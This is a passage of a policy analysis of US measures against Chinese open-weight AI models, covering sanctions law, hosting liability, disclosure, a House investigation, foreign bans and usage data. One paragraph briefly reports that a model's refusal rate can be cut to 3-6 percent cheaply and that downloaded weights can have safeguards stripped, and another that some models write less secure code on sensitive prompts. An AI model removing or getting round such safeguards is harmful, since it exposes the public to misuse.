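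Published weights have a reasonable claim to the exemption. They are a file of information that already exists and that the download site offers to everyone. The main argument against this is that the law's examples, such as books, films, artworks and news feeds, are things people read or look at, while weights are closer to a machine part. The same doubt arises over whether weights are speech, a separate legal question that Vagle calls unclear.

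The Treasury Department has also interpreted the exemption narrowly. Under its regulations for several sanctioned countries, the exemption excludes paid improvements to existing works and works that are unfinished when the parties make their deal. If the department applied the same approach to Moonshot, the published K3 weights would have the best chance of qualifying. A contract for Moonshot's engineers to adapt K3 to an American cloud, or a promise of early access to the next model, would be much less likely to qualify.

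In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption to block Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, because the restrictions interfered with the videos and messages that users exchanged. Those cases were easier than a case about weights would be, since nobody doubted that a video was informational material.

The exemption limits only the president's powers under that act, so Congress could avoid it by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. A statute against hosting Chinese models would still face free-speech objections.

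### Making hosts liable

The administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A president cannot easily create a new right to sue by executive order, so the order would more likely impose penalties under an existing law. The obvious choice is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but using it would again raise the problem of the act's exemption for informational materials.

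The closest precedent is the 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Commerce Department prohibited the company from selling its products in the United States and from updating copies already there, but said that people who kept using the software would face no penalty. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the department could expect most users to stop using it even without the threat of penalties. Model weights can stay useful for longer without updates. A company that runs Qwen to summarize support calls can keep using the same version for years, until a better model makes it unattractive.

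The largest hosts, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, would probably comply quickly with an order against hosts, because they have far more to lose from a dispute with the government than they could earn from K3. But unless the order also restricted what customers bought, American customers could send their requests to a host in Germany or Singapore, or to Moonshot's own service. Their data would then leave the country. If the government's main worry is data reaching China, American hosting helps. The House committees acknowledge, IANS reports, that user data is much less likely to go straight to China from a model on American servers.

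An order against hosts makes more sense if the aim is to deny Chinese developers revenue or to stop American companies from building on their models. But restricting smaller hosts that have no agreement with Moonshot would not reduce its revenue, because they pay it nothing.

### Making users disclose

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed a milder measure, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The people who described the plan named Airbnb as an example. Officials hoped to discourage companies from relying on Chinese technology without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal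 rule.

A disclosure requirement would cover self-hosting and embedding, the two routes that regulators find hardest to see, and would have little effect on hobbyists. A company that used Qwen would have to decide whether the savings were worth the awkwardness of disclosing it on its website. A bank might decide differently from a food delivery service.

The plan depends on companies knowing which models they use. Airbnb chose Qwen and can disclose it, but a retailer that buys a customer service product from a supplier may not know which model is inside. Officials would also have to decide whether a heavily retrained derivative, such as Cursor's Composer 2, still counts as Chinese, and how to treat an American model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers, which contains none of Alibaba's weights. A rule that ignored such cases would be easy to evade, but one that covered them all might require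 notices on so many products that customers stopped reading them.

### The House investigation

The House committees began their joint investigation on April 29, 2026. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) says it covered hosted and open-weight systems from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. Investigators collected documents and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also received classified briefings and met with federal agencies, AI developers and academics. Bot Mutiny, which read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no accusation that any of the three companies broke the law.

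The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that American companies largely had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking the investigators reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Bot Mutiny list the main ones:

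- an American initiative to develop open-weight models
- a standard for recording where a model comes from
- an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process
- a ban on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic government testing of Chinese models

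None of these would stop an individual from downloading a model, or an ordinary company such as Airbnb from using one in its own business. The bill of materials would be better than a website notice because it would come with the product. If Anysphere had supplied one with Composer 2, customers would have learned about Kimi at launch. A dishonest supplier could still leave a model off the list.

The infrastructure ban would extend restrictions furthest beyond government purchasing, and its effect would depend on the meaning of "high-risk functions." The term clearly covers software that decides when to disconnect part of a power grid, but probably not a chatbot that answers questions about electricity bills, even if the same company runs both.

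The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove it, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and Sharma notes that the work is still unfinished after six years. So far, models look easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system could take six months. Sharma agrees that dependence is shallow today but expects it to deepen if companies and governments keep building tools and training engineers around Chinese models. That is a reason to watch how long switching takes and perhaps to support alternatives, but a weaker reason to impose a ban now.

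### The industry's objections and the case for restrictions

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations oppose broad restrictions on open models. Those three companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run any developer's models. Microsoft offers Kimi models on Foundry, and Meta publishes weights of its own. But many small companies also depend on open models, and they would have the most trouble switching to expensive closed ones.

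The House committees accept much of this. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they wrote to DoorDash in July that companies choose Chinese models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization," and to avoid relying on a few proprietary suppliers. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive and high-risk uses. A company can oppose broad restrictions and still accept a ban on Chinese models in missile software. The letter's warning applies more strongly to the administration's ideas, especially liability for hosts, which would stop ordinary businesses from using the largest Chinese models for any purpose.

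The committees reasonably argue that hosting a model on American servers doesn't remove every risk, because the weights themselves may produce harmful output. They cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An American programmer would be exposed to that flaw even if no data reached China. The flaw may be rare in ordinary work, since most business prompts don't mention such topics.

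The committees' evidence on cyberattacks gives less support to restrictions on businesses. They report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. They also describe breaches at South Korean banks where, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but a criminal can download the weights, strip the safeguards and run the model on rented or stolen computing power. Neither a procurement ban nor a notice on Airbnb's website would prevent that. A hosting ban might make it harder for unskilled criminals to get access to a very large model, but it would also remove companies that could notice suspicious requests and cut off the customer.

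Some critics would regulate all models the same way. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of origin. This fits the evidence on cyberattacks well, since an exploit does the same damage whether it was produced with an American or a Chinese model. Sharma also favors inspecting open and closed models alike. The committees argue that ordinary tests may miss some ways Chinese models behave differently. Companies also cannot use tests to determine whether Beijing will allow the next release.

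If a published model fails testing, the government cannot recall it, so it would have to forbid hosts to offer it or businesses to use it. MacCarthy's approach would base the restriction on a test result instead of national origin, but the government would still have to enforce it against the same companies.

An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access. Controls on hosts largely avoid this objection because hosts already have accounts and billing records, so the government can ask them to check customers without restricting who downloads the weights.

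### What a wider ban would involve

In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. The easiest step for the US government would be to order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to remove Chinese models. That would inconvenience many people, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and other copies are already on private machines around the world. Hugging Face would also have to find thousands of derivatives, some of which no longer mention the original model.

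Even if a download ban were lawful, the government could stop determined individuals only by blocking foreign websites or searching people's computers. The ban would also achieve little for small models, since people can pass copies to each other on memory sticks.

A ban on commercial use would be more practical. Large companies have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report a violation, so most would stop without waiting for an inspection. Deciding which derivatives count would again be the difficult part. Investigators could compare a suspect model's weights with the original, as the Beijing court did in Douyin's case, but they would first need a reason to demand the file. A small firm running one Chinese model on an office machine could probably ignore the ban for years.

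Congress has also considered competing with Chinese models instead of banning them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. If American models of similar quality and price became available, companies would have less reason to resist narrow restrictions, but the restrictions would also matter less because companies would have less reason to use Chinese models.

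### Restrictions in other countries

Other governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek's own app and service. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems and devices. Private companies and individuals remained free to use them. The order resembles the American state bans but applies to a national government.

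The Czech Republic explicitly distinguished DeepSeek's service from its model weights. Its cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, and the government banned them from public administration. The warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if users could examine the code and ran the models locally, without connecting to the company's servers. The agency was worried mainly about data reaching China, and a local copy avoids that problem. The exemption would not satisfy the House committees, which also worry about the model's behavior and about dependence on its developer.

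In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order does not affect an Italian company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, because the company sends DeepSeek no data. The company must still follow European privacy law.

Governments can also face foreign pressure over what they host. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure. Because the project was public and government-backed, Washington had leverage that it would not have had over a Malaysian student running the same model on a laptop.

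## What usage data show about the effect of the restrictions

If export controls, license terms and procurement bans have limited the commercial reach of open-weight models, business use should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than expected from their price and quality. Nobody has complete data to check this. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that "much of that use is hard to track." *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the same difficulty for open models in general. The available figures each cover a different part of the market, and they vary widely on how popular Chinese models are.

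### What each source counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of these downloads, although automated downloads inflate the counts, particularly for small models. A broader count by Hugging Face, summarized in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), includes many older and more specialized models. In that count, models above 100 billion parameters, including Kimi K3 and the others that governments worry about most, account for only 1 percent of all-time downloads.

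*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reduced the distortion in download counts by using Hugging Face's internal records. It counted one download per user per day. Most of its comparisons included only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old software keeps fetching models that nobody really uses.

The number of published derivative models shows which models developers like to build on. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, almost all of it from Qwen. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with about 200 more every day. Many of these are hobby projects or converted copies. A company that customizes a model for its own product, as Airbnb did with Qwen, has little reason to publish the result.

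OpenRouter's records of each model's token use can differ sharply from download counts. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen, but Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic had fallen to zero by August 2025. A Xiaomi model released in December 2025 had 27 percent of that traffic within weeks, without a matching number of downloads.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its user base is limited and its traffic leans toward models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere. Its figures also leave out self-hosted models and direct purchases from developers.

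Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 people who make AI decisions at American companies for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. They asked what share of each company's AI work went to each model, then weighted the answers by the scale of the company's applications. The researchers work for Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, uses its customers' spending data to count businesses that buy from model-serving platforms, which offer both open and closed models. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, thinks true adoption of open models is probably lower than this count because some of these businesses use only closed models. But the count also leaves out firms that download a model and run it themselves, so it could be too high or too low.

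Company disclosures show what businesses use a model for. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters built a model on top of an adapted version of Qwen and used it for document-review work that Claude had been doing. The legal software company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. But companies choose what to announce, so these disclosures cannot show how common such cases are.

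### How Chinese and American models compare

The most useful figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from Lambert and Brand, Longpre and colleagues, Tully and colleagues, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's records by employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

| What the source counted | Period | Chinese open models | Other open models | Source |
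|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million American, 163 million European | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of downloads of new models of all kinds, without repeats | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% American | Longpre and colleagues |
| Average weekly share of all OpenRouter tokens | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% | 13.7% from the rest of the world | Aubakirova and colleagues |
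| Share of OpenRouter tokens among the top open models | January 2026 | 72.7% | 27.3% from the rest of the world | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of model use at large American companies | November 2025 | 1% | About 10% | Tully and colleagues |

Both download studies put Chinese models ahead of American ones by 2025, but the size of the lead depends on the method. Longpre and colleagues attribute more than half of the downloads to independent users and online communities, many of whom republish other developers' models in converted form. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported much higher shares from the same project, 44.2 percent for China and 27.9 percent for the United States. The article's total for China alone, 2.7 billion downloads, is larger than the 2.2 billion in Longpre and colleagues' entire study, so it must come from a different count. The most likely source is the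 project's public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's less precise public figures.

The more recent *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) has a similar problem. It compares Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion downloads in six months with Hugging Face's figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, or about 0.9 billion over six months at that rate. Alibaba was probably counting more models or more download sites.

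Academic researchers choose models much as independent developers do. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single model family.

The figure for large companies is far lower than the others. Part of the gap comes from price, because Tully and colleagues' shares approximate money spent. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, compares Kimi K2.5 at $1.20 per million tokens with GPT-5.2 at $4.81, which have the same score on a general index of ability. If Chinese models cost a quarter as much as the others, 1 percent of spending buys about 4 percent of the tokens, which is still a small share.

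### Where the 80 percent and 30 percent claims came from

Between 16 and 24 percent of the startups that pitched to Andreessen Horowitz used Chinese open models, based on figures from Martin Casado, a partner at the firm. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports his later clarification that 20 to 30 percent of applicants used open models, and that 80 percent of those used Chinese ones. Writers on Chinese AI often misquote the 80 percent as the share of all American startups.

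Luong's paper, published in March 2026, still repeats the uncorrected claim, attributing to a partner at the firm a rough estimate that 80 percent of US startups build on Chinese models. Even the lower, corrected figure covers only companies that sought money from one investor, and it does not show how much they used the models.

The second claim is that the Chinese share of AI use rose from about 1.2 percent to 30 percent in a year. Both numbers come from Aubakirova and colleagues, who found that Chinese open models had as little as 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. The claim therefore compares one of the lowest weeks with the highest ones and leaves out the average of 13 percent. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* also presented a share of usage on one marketplace as a share of global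 usage.

Lambert and Brand report an even steeper rise on OpenRouter, from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. They counted only the ten most-used open models each month, while Aubakirova and colleagues included closed models such as Claude. DeepSeek's share shows that the two methods are compatible. In January 2026 it had 31 percent of the open-model tokens, and WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* puts its OpenRouter share that month at around 9 percent. Both figures can be correct if open models handled about 30 percent of all traffic, which is roughly what Aubakirova and colleagues found for late 2025.

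### Before and after five events

None of the restrictions was an experiment, and important new models appear every few weeks. A change in use after a restriction may therefore have nothing to do with it.

#### The DeepSeek device bans

DeepSeek's use grew rapidly after the first governments banned it from their devices in January and February 2025. By June, it had as much as 76 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. Its share fell to 31 percent by January 2026, as Xiaomi and other developers gained share.

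The rise and later decline in DeepSeek's traffic are weak evidence of the bans' effect. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the sudden popularity of its products increased its traffic and alarmed governments. The later decline reflects competition, mostly from other Chinese models that a government worried about China would also object to.

DeepSeek kept growing elsewhere after the Pentagon's order to remove it became law in December 2025. WNYC reports that its OpenRouter share rose from around 9 percent in January 2026 to nearly 20 percent. According to figures that Nolan cites, the company's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about ten times its revenue in all of 2025. No public source separately tracks the devices that the bans covered, so the bans may have worked perfectly on those devices.

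#### Zhipu's Entity Listing

The Commerce Department listed Zhipu (Z.ai) on January 16, 2025. This case allows a somewhat better comparison because Moonshot and MiniMax, which are similar Chinese developers, were not listed. Between November 2024 and November 2025, OpenRouter's customers used 1.18 trillion tokens from Z.ai's models, 1.26 trillion from MiniMax's and 0.92 trillion from Moonshot's.

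Downloads of large models show a similar pattern in 2026. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. After 90 days, this ratio was 7.4 for Z.ai's GLM-5 and 9.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It stayed below 1 for Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7, but also for DeepSeek V3.2, whose developer was not on the list. By July 2026, models from Z.ai and four other Chinese developers held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

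If the listing discouraged programmers from using Z.ai's models, the effect was too small to see in OpenRouter's figures. This is unsurprising, since the listing does not restrict the use of those models. The figures cannot rule out an effect on cautious large companies, which are rare among OpenRouter's customers.

#### The June 2026 order on Anthropic

OpenRouter's traffic after the order gave little reason to think that customers had left Anthropic for good. Ramp's data on American businesses support this conclusion. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent.

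Businesses' move to open models did not speed up much either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* shows that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for model-serving platforms rose from 4.5 percent in January to 5.8 percent in June, or about 0.26 percentage points a month. In July it rose 0.3 points to 6.1 percent, almost the same rate. Kimi K3 also came out that month, so the July rise has more than one possible cause.

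Ramp counts customers, not how much they use, so a company that kept its Anthropic account but moved half its work elsewhere would look unchanged. These figures also cover only American businesses. The foreign customers the order targeted had the most reason to look for another supplier, but there is no similar record of what they did.

#### The September 2026 advisory

In a later update covering the period after August, Kharazian put the share of AI-buying businesses that use model-serving platforms at 6.4 percent. The share had risen 0.3 points since July, a period of at least two months, which was slower growth than in the first half of the year. The September 8 warning from three federal security agencies might have contributed to the slowdown.

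A simpler explanation, though, is that companies that wanted to save money could apparently do so without leaving their American suppliers. Kharazian found that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent, and some businesses told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for their staff. He concluded that open and Chinese models were not driving this change. A difference of a tenth of a point a month is also too small to support any firm conclusion about the advisory.

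#### Kimi K3's license terms

Moonshot attached terms to K3 in July 2026, but Harvey was still building on the model within a month or so, and Microsoft's customers could soon use it through Fireworks AI. The hosting clause therefore left some commercial routes open, though these cases do not show how much use it prevented.

The share of traffic that each host handles would be the best evidence of whether the clause is working as Moonshot intended. OpenRouter records which provider answers each request, so it could check whether independent hosts handle a smaller share of K3's traffic than they did of Kimi K2.5's. A smaller share would suggest that the clause is working, even if K3's total use kept growing. Download counts cannot show this. Comparing the two models' total traffic would not settle it either, because K3 is much larger and needs more expensive machines.

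### Startups, large companies and government suppliers

Startups use Chinese models much more than large companies do. Casado's corrected estimate is that around a fifth of the startups that approached his firm used Chinese open models, while Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models accounted for about 1 percent of use at large companies. The first number is a share of firms and the second approximates a share of spending, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Ramp's data also show that adoption is concentrated among firms that use AI heavily.

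Many large companies were cautious about Chinese models before most of the American restrictions existed. Soon after Qwen 3 was released in April 2025, Lambert argued that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. Willison, who quotes the argument, notes that it includes companies running the models on their own premises, where no data would reach the developer. These companies worry that a model could insert security flaws into the code it writes, which nobody can rule out because outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

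Chinese models can still be used in regulated work, however. Thomson Reuters and Harvey both sell to lawyers, who have strict duties of confidentiality. A law firm that would never install Qwen itself may accept a product built on Qwen if a trusted supplier has tested the product and takes responsibility for it.

None of the surveys reports separate figures for banks, hospitals or government contractors. Federal suppliers have the clearest reason to avoid Chinese models, since Congress could extend its procurement bans to their use of these models, as it did with Huawei equipment. It is not known whether they already use fewer Chinese models than similar companies without federal contracts.

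### Slower adoption or hidden adoption?

These figures could mean that the restrictions, and the fear of further ones, have kept businesses from adopting Chinese models as fast as price and quality would otherwise lead them to. They could also mean that businesses have adopted the models anyway, in ways that nobody counts.

Comparing only open models gives the best evidence for the first reading. Chinese models had over 70 percent of open-model traffic in January 2026 on OpenRouter, where customers can switch easily. Their share was about a tenth at the large companies that Tully and colleagues surveyed two months earlier. General distrust of open models cannot explain that difference, so the models' Chinese origin probably matters to large companies.

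But the law may have little to do with it, since no American rule in force stops an ordinary private company from using Qwen. Ramp lists other obstacles, including the trust that OpenAI and Anthropic have built and their stronger sales channels. Habit matters too, because Llama was still the most common open model at large companies even after it had fallen behind. Open models' share of use at these companies also fell from 19 to 11 percent in a year, which Tully and colleagues partly attribute to the lack of new Llama releases.

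In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the fullest case for the second reading. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative shifts risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. People who lose access to a monitored cloud service may run a model on their own machines, use a host in another country, or turn to a supplier outside Western regulation. Officials then know less about what people are doing. Gomes expects less of this displacement if governments offer monitored, subsidized services alongside the restrictions.

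The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls, which shows that determined buyers evade restrictions on hardware. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69 percent said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is more relevant, but it includes suspected use and was not about open-weight models. Neither example compares the use of a model before and after a restriction.

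Usage probably also shifts to private machines much more often with small models than with one as large as Kimi K3, which few people could run themselves.

There are some signs that private use is growing. The AI Wire reports that the number of Hugging Face projects in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, grew by 464 percent in the first seven months of 2026. It also reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese ones. A company that has banned Chinese models could be using one under an American name, and it would probably be counted as American in a survey.

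Both trends could have causes other than the restrictions. Local use grows as small models improve, and American developers build on Chinese models because it costs less than training one from scratch. Cursor did not mention Kimi in its announcement of Composer 2, even though no law at the time restricted its choice of model. Visible use has also kept rising on OpenRouter and among Ramp's customers, whereas large-scale displacement would tend to reduce it.

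The evidence therefore supports the first reading better, but only in a weak form. Large American companies use Chinese models less than price and test scores alone would predict, mainly for reasons that predate the restrictions. Some use is certainly hidden, but there is no good evidence that the restrictions have caused more of it to be hidden.

A ban covering federal contractors, as the House committees recommend, would allow a much better test. Researchers could compare contractors with similar companies that have no federal business, before and after the ban took effect. Besides examining bills from hosting companies, they would need to ask both groups about the models they host themselves and the models inside software they buy. If contractors' hosting bills fell while their self-hosting rose, that would be evidence of displacement.
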